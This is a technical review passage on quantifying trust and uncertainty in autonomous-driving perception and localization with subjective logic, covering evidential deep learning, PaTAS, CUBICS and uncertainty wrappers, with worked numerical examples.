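The roadside study could use the vehicle's precise position as a reference. Orf, Ochs and colleagues (2025), in *Online Performance Assessment of Multi-Source-Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems Using Subjective Logic*, dealt with the case where that position is itself in doubt. Their test car, based on an Audi A6, had three ways of locating itself:

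- satellite positioning, backed up by motion sensors when the signal is lost
- odometry, which calculates movement from the turning of the wheels
- SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), which here matches laser scans of the surroundings

None of them serves as the truth. Instead, the method checks whether they agree about how the car is moving.

Ten times a second, the method sorts each source's forward and sideways change in position since the last step into bins. A single step provides very little evidence. With ten bins and W = 10, it gives a belief of 0.09 in one bin and an uncertainty mass of 0.91. The method therefore combines many steps into one opinion per source. It then calculates the degree of conflict between two sources and flags any conflict above a threshold.

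Orf and colleagues tested the method on a drive through a Karlsruhe tunnel that blocked the satellite signal for about 140 seconds. They also created two deliberately bad sources: a version of SLAM whose position estimate froze after the tunnel entrance, and a version of odometry with a poorly fitting model of the car.

The method detected the frozen position through a high conflict that lasted as long as the fault. It also detected a jump in the satellite position at the tunnel exit, as a spike in the conflict with SLAM. But the jump happened because the returning signal corrected drift that had built up inside the tunnel, so the spike came when the position became right again. Slow drift is hard to detect this way because it changes each step very little.

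The spike does not show which source was wrong either. Orf and colleagues plotted it as SLAM assessed against satellite positioning, although SLAM was reliable throughout and the satellite position had drifted. With three sources, a system could look for the one that disagrees with the other two, but this fails if two are wrong in the same way. Odometry and satellite positioning agreed best while the signal was missing and satellite positioning was least reliable, because the satellite system was then also estimating its position from the car's motion.

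The method flagged odometry almost continuously for most of the drive, even with the better model. Orf and colleagues take this as a sign that odometry performs poorly on its own over long distances. But a car that switched to a fallback at every flag would hardly ever use odometry. The results show that the method can detect certain faults, but they come from a single drive, so they do not establish how often it would miss faults or raise false alarms.

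### A lot of evidence from a weak check

All these checks make mistakes, and the counting rule does not account for them. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails in 10% of frames, and a monitor catches 70% of the failures and never raises a false alarm. In 1,000 frames, the monitor catches 70 of the 100 failures and counts the other 30 as passes, which gives 930 passes and 70 failures. With W = 2 and a = 0.5, P is 0.93 and u is 0.002, although the true success rate is 0.90.

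More frames make the opinion more certain but no more accurate:

| Frames | Passes counted | Failures counted | u | P | 95% range for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 7 | 0.020 | 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 930 | 70 | 0.002 | 0.93 | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| 100,000 | 93,000 | 7,000 | 0.00002 | 0.93 | 0.928 to 0.932 |

The range still includes the true value of 0.90 after 100 frames but not after 1,000, even if every frame is independent. The uncertainty mass shrinks as the monitor makes more checks, whether or not the checks are good.

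Trust discounting does not solve this. Multiplying belief and disbelief by 0.7 raises u to 0.30, which is a useful warning. But it also lowers P from 0.93 to 0.80, towards the base rate of 0.5, so the estimate is now too low.

If engineers know how often the monitor errs, they can correct the count. Let f be the detector's true failure rate, c the share of failures that the monitor catches, and g the share of correct frames that it wrongly flags. The share of frames flagged is then:

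m = f·c + (1 − f)·g, so f = (m − g)/(c − g)

In the example, m is 0.07, the catch rate c is 0.7 and g is 0, which gives the correct failure rate of 0.10. But suppose engineers know c only from a test in which the monitor caught 14 of 20 failures. The 95% confidence interval for c then runs from 46% to 88%, which puts the detector's success rate between about 0.85 and 0.92. That range is far wider than an uncertainty mass of 0.002 suggests. The catch rate may also be different in fog than in the test.

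Researchers can sometimes estimate a catch rate without knowing the truth. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this for lane-keeping assistants, which show the driver whether they can detect the lane markings. It compares three signals over 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 car models: the displayed status, the confidence of a separate camera system, and the driver's steering. The paper's model assumes that in any given second the markings are either hard to see or not, and that each signal has its own rates of missed and false alarms.

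Three signals are just enough for this. The frequencies of their eight possible combinations give seven independent numbers, enough to solve for the model's seven unknowns: two error rates per signal and the share of seconds in which the markings are hard to see. Two signals would give only three numbers for five unknowns. Yang and colleagues estimate that the displayed status flagged only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to see. At that catch rate, the monitor in the example would estimate the pedestrian detector's success rate at 0.95.

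The calculation assumes that the signals err independently once the true state is known. This is doubtful because the lane-keeping assistant and the separate system both use cameras facing the same road, and glare could affect both. The model would count their shared misses as seconds in which the markings were easy to see, so the true catch rate could be lower than 47%.

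## Evidence from the network's own outputs and training

The checks so far compare the detector's output with information from outside it. Evidence can also come from the numbers the detector computes for each image and from the data and methods used to train it. This evidence is available as soon as the network has processed an image, without a radar or a two-second wait. But it includes no count of passes or failures, so engineers have to decide how much evidence a given number is worth.

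### A network that outputs evidence

Most classifiers end with a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each of the network's final numbers and divides each result by their sum. The division produces probabilities but discards the overall size of the results. For example, results of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, and so do results of 900, 50 and 50.

Evidential deep learning keeps the size and treats it as an amount of evidence. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced softmax with a function that outputs a non-negative number eₖ for each of K classes. These numbers determine a Dirichlet distribution and an opinion:

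αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = α₁ + … + α_K, bₖ = eₖ/S, u = K/S

This is the counting rule for several outcomes, with a prior weight of W = K and equal base rates, except that the network estimates the evidence from a single image instead of counting events. The projected probability of class k is αₖ/S.

*Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Fusion for Multi-Modal Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) works through an example with three object classes. For one object, a detector outputs 13.533, 0.004 and 0.003, so S is 16.541. Belief in the first class is 13.533/16.541 = 0.82, belief in the other two is close to zero, and u is 3/16.541 = 0.18. The projected probability of the first class is 0.88.

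An evidential opinion is about what a box contains, so the car can't directly fuse it with a monitor's opinion about whether the detector is working well. Like the network's score, it exists only for objects the detector has boxed.

### How training sets the amount of evidence

Nobody labels images with the correct amount of evidence. The network learns it indirectly, by minimising this loss over the training images:

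L = Σₖ [(yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)/(S + 1)] + λ·KL

Here yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p̂ₖ is the projected probability. The first term is the squared error, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a Dirichlet containing only the evidence for wrong classes is from the flat Dirichlet, so it penalises misleading evidence. The factor λ sets the strength of the penalty. Sensoy and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data.

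In the three-class example, the loss is 0.03 if the first class is correct. If the second class is correct, the first two terms add up to 1.67, and the penalty adds 2.9 at full strength. An output with no evidence has a loss of 0.83 in either case. The loss is therefore lowest when the network produces a lot of evidence for images it classifies correctly and little for those it tends to get wrong.

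Sensoy and colleagues trained an evidential network on handwritten digits and then showed it letters. Its predictions were much closer to equal probability for every class than those of the comparison methods. When they rotated an image of the digit 1, an ordinary network confidently classified it as a 2 and then as a 5, while the evidential network's uncertainty u rose sharply after about 50°. Its accuracy on normal digits was 99.3%, about the same as for the other methods. The images were small and contained one object each, which makes them much easier to classify than street scenes.

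### Why the learned uncertainty mass does not measure missing evidence

Under the counting rule, u shrinks because more checks have taken place. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that this kind of training cannot teach a network to do the same. The distribution should be much narrower after ten thousand observations than after ten, but the loss compares one prediction with one label, so it contains no information about the number of observations.

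In the formula above, the variance term always falls as S grows if the class probabilities are fixed, so more evidence lowers the loss, and only the penalty limits the evidence. In the 2018 version, the penalty doesn't apply to the correct class. If an image's label is never in doubt, the loss therefore keeps falling as evidence for that class grows, regardless of the training set's size.

Bengs and colleagues simulated the simpler case of a fair coin, with a penalty on all evidence. They calculated which distribution over the chance of heads minimised the loss. The table gives the width of that distribution as entropy, where 0 means complete certainty and 9.97 means complete ignorance.

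| λ | After 100 tosses | After 10,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 6.53 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 8.19 | 4.94 |
| 10 | 9.68 | 6.53 |

The distribution narrows with more tosses, except at the smallest λ, where it shows complete certainty from the start. But it is exactly as wide after 10,000 tosses with λ = 10 as after 100 tosses with λ = 0.1, so the developer's choice of λ can affect the width as much as a hundredfold difference in data.

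For networks that classify images, the amount of data may not matter at all. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found errors in the proofs by Bengs and colleagues but reached a similar conclusion by another route. They analysed a family of related losses that penalise all evidence. For the versions based on the logarithm of the probability, ideal training gives

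αₖ = 1 + pₖ/λ, and so u = K/(K + 1/λ)

where pₖ is the true probability of class k for the image. With three classes, u is 0.23 for λ = 0.1 and 0.03 for λ = 0.01, however many images the training set contains. (The 2018 loss uses squared errors and a narrower penalty, so this formula doesn't apply to it exactly.) Shen and colleagues also trained networks on samples of increasing size. Test accuracy rose, but the networks' measure of missing knowledge stayed almost constant.

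They instead attribute the method's good results on unfamiliar images to training, which raises the total evidence on familiar images but often leaves it lower on others. The total therefore works as an out-of-distribution score, a measure of how much an input differs from the training data. In their tests on small photographs, detection of unfamiliar images improved as λ got smaller. By the formula, a smaller λ also pushes u towards zero on familiar images, so tuning the network to detect unfamiliar images makes its predictions on familiar ones look better supported by evidence.

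A car that used this u without adjustment could make serious errors. The output in the three-class example corresponds to about 13.5 observations. If the car added these to ten real checks by a monitor, the network's estimate would outweigh the checks, and retraining with a different λ could change the balance without any new data.

### Attempts to repair the method

Recent work mostly accepts the criticism. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, prove again that u depends on a training setting and not on the sample size. Their remedy is to calculate the evidence separately:

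eₖ(x) = n × density(x) × pₖ(x)

Here n is the number of training images, and the density describes how common inputs like x are among them. Evidence now increases with n and is low where training images are sparse. In theory, the distribution narrows around the true class probabilities as n increases.

The evidence from this formula depends on the units chosen for the inputs, because a density is a quantity per unit of volume. Doubling the scale of ten input features divides the density, and with it the evidence, by 1,024. Densities are also hard to estimate for images, and Shen and colleagues found that earlier density-based methods could perform poorly even with a moderate number of dimensions.

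*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defends the method by reinterpreting the evidence as the network's estimate of what a label would add in a Bayesian update, scaled by a factor that sets its influence. Under this interpretation, u describes how spread out the class probabilities are for one input, given a fixed network. It excludes uncertainty about the network's weights, which more training data should reduce, and Liu and colleagues agree that u does not fall to zero with unlimited data. Their generalised version performed about as well as existing versions.

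*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary softmax classifier is almost an evidential network, because its exponentiated outputs can serve as the parameters αₖ without the added 1. In a speech-command test, simplified networks, including a softmax version, were about as good as the original method at withholding doubtful answers. But without the added 1, K/S can exceed 1, so it is no longer an uncertainty mass. For example, three classes with αₖ = 0.5 each give K/S = 2.

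Others still use the method as a rough indicator of uncertainty. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), for example, models how people click on search results. It stops training early and adds a term that rewards wider distributions, so that the distribution doesn't collapse to a single point.

Shen and colleagues recommend a repair that starts with training an ensemble, a group of networks for the same task, each on a different random subset of the data. The networks' outputs should match where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. A single evidential network then learns to reproduce the spread of those outputs, so the car has to run only one network. In their tests, this measure of missing knowledge behaved as it should, and the method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and wrong answers. It requires more training because developers have to train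 the whole ensemble first.

### PaTAS: passing trust through the network

An evidential network is trained as if its data were correct. If someone has mislabelled a thousand pedestrians as lamp posts, the network learns to produce strong evidence for "lamp post" when shown a pedestrian. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a "parallel trust assessment system" that runs beside a network and leaves its outputs unchanged. The system attaches an opinion to every input, weight and neuron about whether reliable evidence supports that quantity. The final opinion is therefore not a probability that the output is right.

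PaTAS works in four steps:

1. Engineers supply an opinion on each input feature, such as a pixel, and on each training label. If they know nothing, the opinion is vacuous.
2. During training, PaTAS forms opinions about the weights. After each batch of images, every weight has a gradient, which shows how strongly the batch pushes it to change. For each neuron, PaTAS counts small gradients as positive evidence and large ones as negative. It adjusts the result for trust in the labels and fuses it into the weights' existing opinions. It then lowers these opinions further if the inputs or labels are untrustworthy.
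3. When the network processes a new image, PaTAS follows the same structure with opinions in place of numbers. Where a neuron multiplies an input by a weight, PaTAS discounts the input's opinion by the weight's projected probability. Where the neuron adds up the products, PaTAS applies averaging fusion.
4. To assess one particular output, PaTAS can include only the neurons that were active for that image.

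Suppose a neuron has two fully trusted inputs, and its weights have projected probabilities of 0.75 and 0.3. Discounting turns the input opinions into (0.75, 0, 0.25) and (0.3, 0, 0.7), in the order belief, disbelief, uncertainty mass. Averaging their evidence gives (0.63, 0, 0.37). A badly trained weight can therefore raise the uncertainty mass, but only a distrusted input can create disbelief. The calculation doesn't use the size of the weights, so an input that barely affects the output counts as much as one that decides it.

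#### Poisoned images and wrong labels

In the main poisoning experiment, Ouattara and colleagues put a small patch in the corner of a third of the images in a set of handwritten digits and swapped the labels of the patched 6s and 9s. The resulting network recognised only 1% of 6s with the patch, but it still recognised 97.6% of normal 6s, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the fault.

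PaTAS gave a belief of 0.88 for normal 3s and 0.50 for normal 6s, so it flagged the class with the hidden fault. But Ouattara and colleagues had specified which pixels and labels to distrust. The experiment shows that PaTAS can carry distrust in the data through to the right outputs, but it does not show that PaTAS can find the bad data. The belief was also 0.50 for 6s with the patch, so the weights alone did not separate the harmless images from the dangerous ones.

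A check on the inputs did separate patched images from normal ones. It compares each pixel with its usual values in the training data and converts the result into an opinion. With clean data as the reference, the separation was perfect, and the check needed no knowledge of the patch. With the poisoned training set as the reference, its score fell to about 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

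Another experiment gave PaTAS no information about the labels. Ouattara and colleagues changed a share of them at random and read off the belief for a fully trusted input:

| Labels changed | Test accuracy | Belief, nothing known about labels | Belief, share of wrong labels known | Labels that contradict confident predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.9% | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 94.7% | 0.682 | 0.951 | 9.9% |
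| 30% | 93.7% | 0.682 | 0.872 | 28.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 0.681 | 0.805 | 46.1% |

Belief drops as soon as some labels are wrong, but it doesn't show how many. With 10% wrong labels, almost every batch contains some, and each wrong label causes large gradients. The levels are also hard to compare. Belief is higher when 50% of the labels are wrong and the share is known (0.805) than when 10% are wrong and the share is unknown (0.682). The last column comes from a simpler method, which counts the training labels that contradict the network's confident predictions. It recovers the share of wrong labels almost exactly, though it needs access to the training data.

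Large gradients can also have harmless causes, such as images that are hard to classify even with correct labels. The result also depends on the threshold PaTAS uses to separate small gradients from large ones. On a medical dataset with fully trusted data, lowering this threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced belief from 0.88 to 0.62. Ouattara and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure a healthy reference level first and react to drops from it.

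#### Unfamiliar inputs

Ouattara and colleagues also compared PaTAS with other methods on unfamiliar and corrupted images, using the same scale from 0.5 to 1. They trained networks on either digits or small pictures of clothing.

| Method | Trained on digits, shown clothing | Trained on digits, shown corrupted digits | Trained on clothing, shown digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.883 | 0.631 | 0.805 |
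| Evidential deep learning | 0.883 | 0.547 | 0.767 |
| Input check alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.481 |
| PaTAS with input check | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.781 |
| Distance from training data inside the network | 0.978 | 0.743 | 0.988 |

Evidential deep learning was no better than the plain softmax score in any of the three tests. The input check did best in the first two, and passing its opinions through the network made detection slightly worse. The input check failed in the third test because clothing pictures vary so much that the pixels of a digit all fall within the normal range for clothing.

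That weakness matters for driving, where every pixel can take almost any value. On photographs of traffic signs, the check scored 0.545, barely better than chance. PaTAS is also slow. On a small network, it multiplied the computing time for a single image by almost 15 and cut training speed from 2,200 steps per second to about 7. Ouattara and colleagues suggest running the training part afterwards from saved data.

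#### DeepTrust, the forerunner

The idea of computing trust alongside a network goes back to DeepTrust, which Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan published in 2020. DeepTrust uses opinions about the training data to assess a trained network. It replaces each addition in the network with opinion fusion and each multiplication with opinion multiplication.

Ouattara and colleagues object that these operators are incompatible, because multiplication applies to opinions about two different statements and fusion to opinions about the same one. PaTAS avoids the mismatch by treating each weighted input as a separate source with an opinion about the neuron's output. This makes the algebra consistent, but it is still an analogy, because an input such as a pixel does not hold opinions. Ouattara and colleagues also note that DeepTrust defines its calculation for only one layer. They could not include it in their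 comparison because it has no public implementation.

### Opinions about the training data

PaTAS takes opinions about training data as input but does not prescribe where they come from. *Assessing Trustworthiness of AI Training Dataset using Subjective Logic* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for forming such opinions about whole datasets. The procedure splits a statement such as "the dataset is not biased" into parts that engineers can check, in this case "the dataset is accurate" and "the dataset is representative". Agreement between the people who labelled the images is evidence of accuracy, and comparing the dataset with the population it should represent gives evidence about representativeness. Fusion combines the sources for each part, and multiplication combines the parts.

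The counting rule is one of three rules they use to turn evidence into an opinion. The second replaces the prior weight W with a measured amount of uncertain evidence. The third fixes u in advance and divides the remainder between belief and disbelief in proportion to the evidence. Nine favourable findings and one unfavourable one give (0.75, 0.08, 0.17) under the counting rule with W = 2, but (0.63, 0.07, 0.30) under the third rule if the engineer fixes u at 0.3. The third rule makes sense if something other than the number of findings limits how strong the evidence can be, but someone has to justify the choice of 0.3.

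Ouattara and colleagues applied the method to traffic-sign images and measured bias by how unevenly the images were spread across classes. In an illustration with six classes, the largest has 2,000 images and two rare classes have 100 each, or 1.9% of the data per class. Class balance is easy to measure but covers only part of the problem. A pedestrian dataset could contain equal numbers of pedestrians and cyclists but no images taken at night.

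### Turning disagreement and unfamiliarity into opinions

Many developers already have an ensemble or an out-of-distribution score and want to use it as evidence, but there is no natural way to convert either one. Suppose five networks output probabilities of 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7 that the same box contains a person. Counting each network as one vote gives five votes for "person" and, with W = 2, the opinion (0.71, 0, 0.29). Another option is to choose the Beta distribution with the same mean (0.8) and variance (0.005) as the five probabilities. Its parameters add up to 0.8 × 0.2/0.005 − 1 = 31, which gives u = 2/31 = 0.06 and the opinion (0.77, 0.17, 0.06).

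The same outputs thus produce an uncertainty mass of 0.29 or 0.06, depending on the conversion. Both conversions can overstate the evidence. With votes, adding 95 more networks would reduce u to 0.02, although all the networks had learned from the same data. With the Beta distribution, u falls to zero if the five networks agree exactly, even if they all make the same mistake.

It is also unclear whether a high out-of-distribution score should increase disbelief or the uncertainty mass u. Suppose the car's opinion about its detector is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), with a base rate of 0.5, and the current image is stranger than 80% of normal images. Multiplying belief and disbelief by 0.2 and moving the rest to u gives (0.18, 0.01, 0.81), with a projected probability of 0.59. Multiplying belief and u by 0.2 and moving the rest to disbelief instead gives (0.18, 0.81, 0.01), with a projected probability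 of 0.19.

Raising u is usually easier to defend, since a network can be right about an unfamiliar image. The factor of 0.2 is still arbitrary. In normal driving, one image in five is at least this unfamiliar, so the factor would remove most of the trust in the detector many times a minute. Developers can replace the factor with a measurement by running the detector on labelled images, grouping them by score and counting passes and failures in each group. The counting rule then applies, but only to the kinds of unfamiliar image in the labelled set.

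## Starting from test results and operating conditions

The opinion about a detector need not be vacuous at the start of its first drive, because the manufacturer has already tested the detector on labelled images. Engineers can enter the test results as counts of passes and failures, or use them only to set the base rate. This choice determines how quickly run-time evidence can change the opinion.

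Suppose a detector found 950 of 1,000 pedestrians in its tests, and then fails 10 of its first 20 checks on a foggy road. With W = 2, the projected probability P develops as follows:

| How the test result enters | P before the drive | P after 10 passes and 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 950 passes and 50 failures | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Scaled down to 19 passes and 1 failure | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Base rate of 0.95, no counts | 0.95 | 0.54 |

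If the car's trust estimate for a detector starts from the full test counts, it stays high even when the detector has just failed half its run-time checks. Starting from only the base rate avoids this, but then a short run of chance failures can outweigh a thousand tests. The tests should count for more when road conditions closely match the test conditions.

### Turning test metrics into opinions

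*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) starts from a network that recognises German traffic signs. A self-driving car on a motorway has to notice roadworks signs so that it can hand control back to the driver. The network was 98% accurate overall on 12,629 test images, but only 480 of them showed a roadworks sign. A network that missed all 480 could still be 96% accurate.

Recall for roadworks signs is therefore the better measure. The network recognised 470 and missed 10, so its recall is also 98%. The counting rule turns these counts into the opinion (0.975, 0.021, 0.004). The matching Beta distribution has a 95% range from 96.2% to 98.9%.

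Herd and Burton then weaken the opinion with trust discounting. The discount factor is the belief component of a second opinion about whether the recall figure can be trusted.

One source of doubt is the network's calibration, which they measure with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability a network states and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. For the 480 signs, the squared differences add up to 2.148, which Herd and Burton treat as 2.148 failures. Their formulas give a belief of 0.991 in the calibration, and discounting changes the recall opinion to (0.967, 0.021, 0.013). The 95% range now starts at about 94%, the cautious figure they recommend in place of 98%. (The paper arrives at 94% with two slips that nearly cancel: it prints too small an uncertainty mass for the calibration, and its ranges match a 99% interval.)

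This step is hard to justify statistically. Poor calibration does not change the number of signs the network missed. The Brier score also measures more than calibration. For example, a network that is right half the time and always outputs a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25.

Doubt about the test data is more clearly connected to recall. Engineers can list combinations of conditions, such as fog on a wet road in the evening, and calculate the share that the dataset contains. Herd and Burton use this share to discount the opinion again. Their lower limit for recall falls to 91% if the dataset covers 99% of the combinations, and to 70% if it covers 90%.

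The second figure, 70%, could be too low or too high, because a count of combinations does not show how often each one occurs. If the missing combinations make up 10% of driving, overall recall would still be about 0.9 × 0.975 = 88% even if the network missed every sign in them. If they make up half of all driving, recall could fall below 70%. Herd and Burton acknowledge that experiments still have to show how well the discounted distributions match the real statistical uncertainty. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) later used opinions to judge whether such measurements meet a safety requirement.

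### One opinion per situation

CUBICS, a method by Herd and colleagues, keeps test results from different conditions separate instead of using a single global failure rate. Engineers choose a few context dimensions, such as rain (yes or no), wind (high or low) and time (day or night). Each combination of values is a situation, so these three dimensions give eight. CUBICS keeps a separate opinion about the detector for each situation, and new evidence changes only the opinions for situations in which it may have been collected. The evidence can come from tests or from shadow mode, in which the detector runs in a moving car without controlling it.

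CUBICS also maintains an opinion about each context dimension and multiplies these opinions to estimate how often each situation occurs. It then uses deduction to combine the situations into one overall opinion, weighting each by how likely it is.

Multiplying the opinions about the dimensions assumes that the dimensions are independent, but weather varies with time of day. If 2% of driving takes place in fog and 10% at dawn or dusk, multiplying gives 0.2% for driving in fog at dawn or dusk. If half of the driving in fog takes place at those hours, the true share is 1%.

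Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The opinions started fully uncertain and approached the true rates, but opinions about rare situations kept a larger uncertainty mass. This confirms that the method of updating opinions works when the failure rate within each situation is constant, as it was in the simulation.

### A pedestrian detector in fog

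For a more realistic test, Herd and colleagues trained the detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a large set of labelled driving images. They counted how many people it found and missed in the 10,000 validation images, using the dataset's labels for weather and time of day.

| Situation | Found | Missed | u | P | 95% range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
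| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 | 0.64 to 0.66 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.005 | 0.581 | 0.53 to 0.63 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.10 to 0.44 |

The pooled recall is almost the same as the recall on clear days, so it does not reveal the problem in fog. The fog sample has only 22 people, and it provides less evidence than 22 independent checks if several of them appear in the same image. But even the top of the range for fog, 0.44, is far below the pooled recall. More tests would show how bad the detector is in fog, and until then an engineer has good reason to restrict its use there.

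The overall opinion from deduction also has a projected probability of 0.653, but its uncertainty mass is 0.00174, about 21 times that of the pooled opinion. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the factor is between 15 and 25. Herd and colleagues attribute the difference to two sources of uncertainty that pooling hides: some situations have little data, and nobody knows exactly how often each situation occurs.

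Those doubts do not explain a factor of 21. If the recall in each situation and the situation's share of the total are both estimated from the same people, the counts together give a single Dirichlet distribution. Summing its components gives the Beta distribution for the pooled counts, apart from small differences in the priors. Most of the extra uncertainty mass would then come from the deduction operator, which only approximates the spread.

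Separate opinions are more useful when the mix of conditions changes, because the pooled opinion cannot provide the expected recall for a new mix or for a single condition. Only 0.09% of the people in the dataset appear in fog at dawn or dusk. On a route where that share is 5%, the expected recall falls from 0.653 to about 0.633, and during a drive through such fog it is 0.25.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) weight failure rates by expected use without Subjective Logic. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, they estimate the probability that a classifier will misclassify a random input from real operation. They combine the expected distribution of inputs with tests of how often small changes to an input lead to a wrong label. Their case studies include underwater and ground robots.

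### How sensitive the situation estimates are

When Herd and colleagues varied the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9, the projected probability stayed at 0.65 for clear days and rose from 0.22 to 0.28 for fog at dawn or dusk. In one extreme case, the dataset's foggy nights contained only one truck, and the detector missed it. Dividing detections by trucks gives a recall of zero, whereas the opinion has a projected probability of 0.33 and an uncertainty mass of 0.67.

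Wrongly labelled situations do more damage. Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day evidence into other situations and found that the estimates for those situations became too optimistic, especially where data were scarce. Moving even 1% of the clear-day results into fog adds about 28 people found and 15 missed to the 22 already there, which raises P from 0.25 to 0.51.

They conclude that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations without making the estimates overconfident, and they report that the uncertainty mass rises. But under the counting rule, added evidence always lowers this mass. In this example, u for fog falls from 0.083 to 0.030, so the estimate gets worse but looks better supported.

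Adding dimensions makes each situation more uniform but leaves less data for it. Ten dimensions with three values each would give 59,049 situations, most of them with little or no evidence. With too few dimensions, the estimate for a situation can miss a weakness within it, such as poor detection of pedestrians in dark clothing at night. CUBICS also counts a missed pedestrian far away as heavily as one directly in front of the car.

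### When the car does not know which situation it is in

A car cannot always determine whether it is in fog, so CUBICS divides each result among the possible situations. If the car estimates a probability of 0.8 for clear air and 0.2 for fog, a failure adds 0.8 of a failure to the opinion for clear air and 0.2 to the one for fog. Passes are divided the same way.

This rule ignores what the result itself reveals about the situation. Suppose the detector fails in 35% of checks in clear air and 75% in fog. A failure is then a sign of fog, and Bayes' rule gives:

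P(fog | failure) = (0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.35) = 0.35

The failure should count 0.35 towards fog, but CUBICS counts it as 0.2. A pass makes fog less likely, so it should count only 0.09, but CUBICS again counts it as 0.2. The opinion for fog therefore receives too few failures and too many passes, and the opinion for clear air receives too many failures and too few passes.

The error does not average out over time. If the car estimates the probability of fog at 0.2 in 1,000 checks and at 0.8 in another 1,000, and these estimates are accurate, the detector will fail about 430 times in the first group and 670 times in the second.

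| Situation | True failure rate | Estimate with CUBICS | Estimate with Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.35 | 0.8 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fog | 0.75 | 0.2 × 0.43 + 0.8 × 0.67 = 0.62 | 0.75 |

The gap between the two situations shrinks from 0.40 to 0.14. Each opinion has an uncertainty mass of only 0.002, yet the 95% range for fog, 0.59 to 0.65, excludes the true value. The car would overestimate the detector in fog, where it is weakest. With a better weather estimator that is 95% confident in each case, the estimates would be 0.39 and 0.71.

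Bayes' rule requires the same failure rates that the car is trying to estimate. The car can use its current estimates and refine them as results arrive, but this works only if its information about the weather varies. If it always assigns fog a probability of 0.2, it can estimate the overall failure rate, 43%, but not the rate for each of the two situations. Neither CUBICS experiment tests fractional updates, because the simulation provided the exact situation and the driving images were labelled.

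### Uncertainty wrappers

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019), from the Fraunhofer institute IESE, introduced a different way to link test results to operating conditions. An uncertainty wrapper is a separate program that surrounds a network and estimates the probability that the network's current output is wrong. It does not need access to the network's internals.

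A wrapper accounts for three causes of error: the network's general limits, poor input such as an image taken in rain, and use outside the intended scope, such as in a country whose signs were not in its training data. For input quality, engineers list measurable factors such as rain, darkness and distance. An algorithm then builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these factors that sorts the test images into groups with similar error rates. The data thus determine the situations, whereas in CUBICS engineers define them in advance.

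A second set of labelled images, which must be representative of real use, provides an upper bound on the error rate in each group. If the network makes no errors on 200 images in a group, the exact binomial bound at 99.9% confidence is still 3.4%. The Beta distribution behind an opinion based on 200 passes and no failures gives the same bound. But the wrapper reports only the bound, which can be high because the network performs poorly or because the group is small, while an opinion distinguishes between these two causes.

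The wrapper merges small groups with their neighbours to keep the bounds useful. Two of the studies below set the minimum group size at 50 or 200 cases, so the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk would have been too few to form their own group. CUBICS reports such a situation with a large uncertainty mass, but a wrapper can merge it into a larger group, where it is no longer visible.

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes a wrapper for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The simulated weather was based on ten years of German records, and the bounds were set at 99.99% confidence. The wrapper's estimates had a Brier score of 0.122, compared with 0.203 for using the overall error rate as every estimate, and they almost never understated the errors. However, the simulator also supplied facts about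 each pedestrian, such as the distance. A real car would not know the distance to a pedestrian its detector had missed.

A decision tree's estimate can also jump suddenly. If the tree splits on whether a pedestrian is more than 15 metres away, the estimate can change sharply between 14.9 and 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives, but all of them understated the errors much more often than the tree did. The best, which averages many trees, had a slightly better Brier score of 0.119, but about half of that score came from overconfidence.

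Wrappers also work outside driving. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, applied them to networks that identify cell types in blood samples from 100 donors. For lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, the estimates improved when the wrapper took into account how densely similar cells cluster in the sample. All samples were within scope, so they did not build the part of the wrapper that checks this, and the study does not show how well a wrapper recognises unsuitable input.

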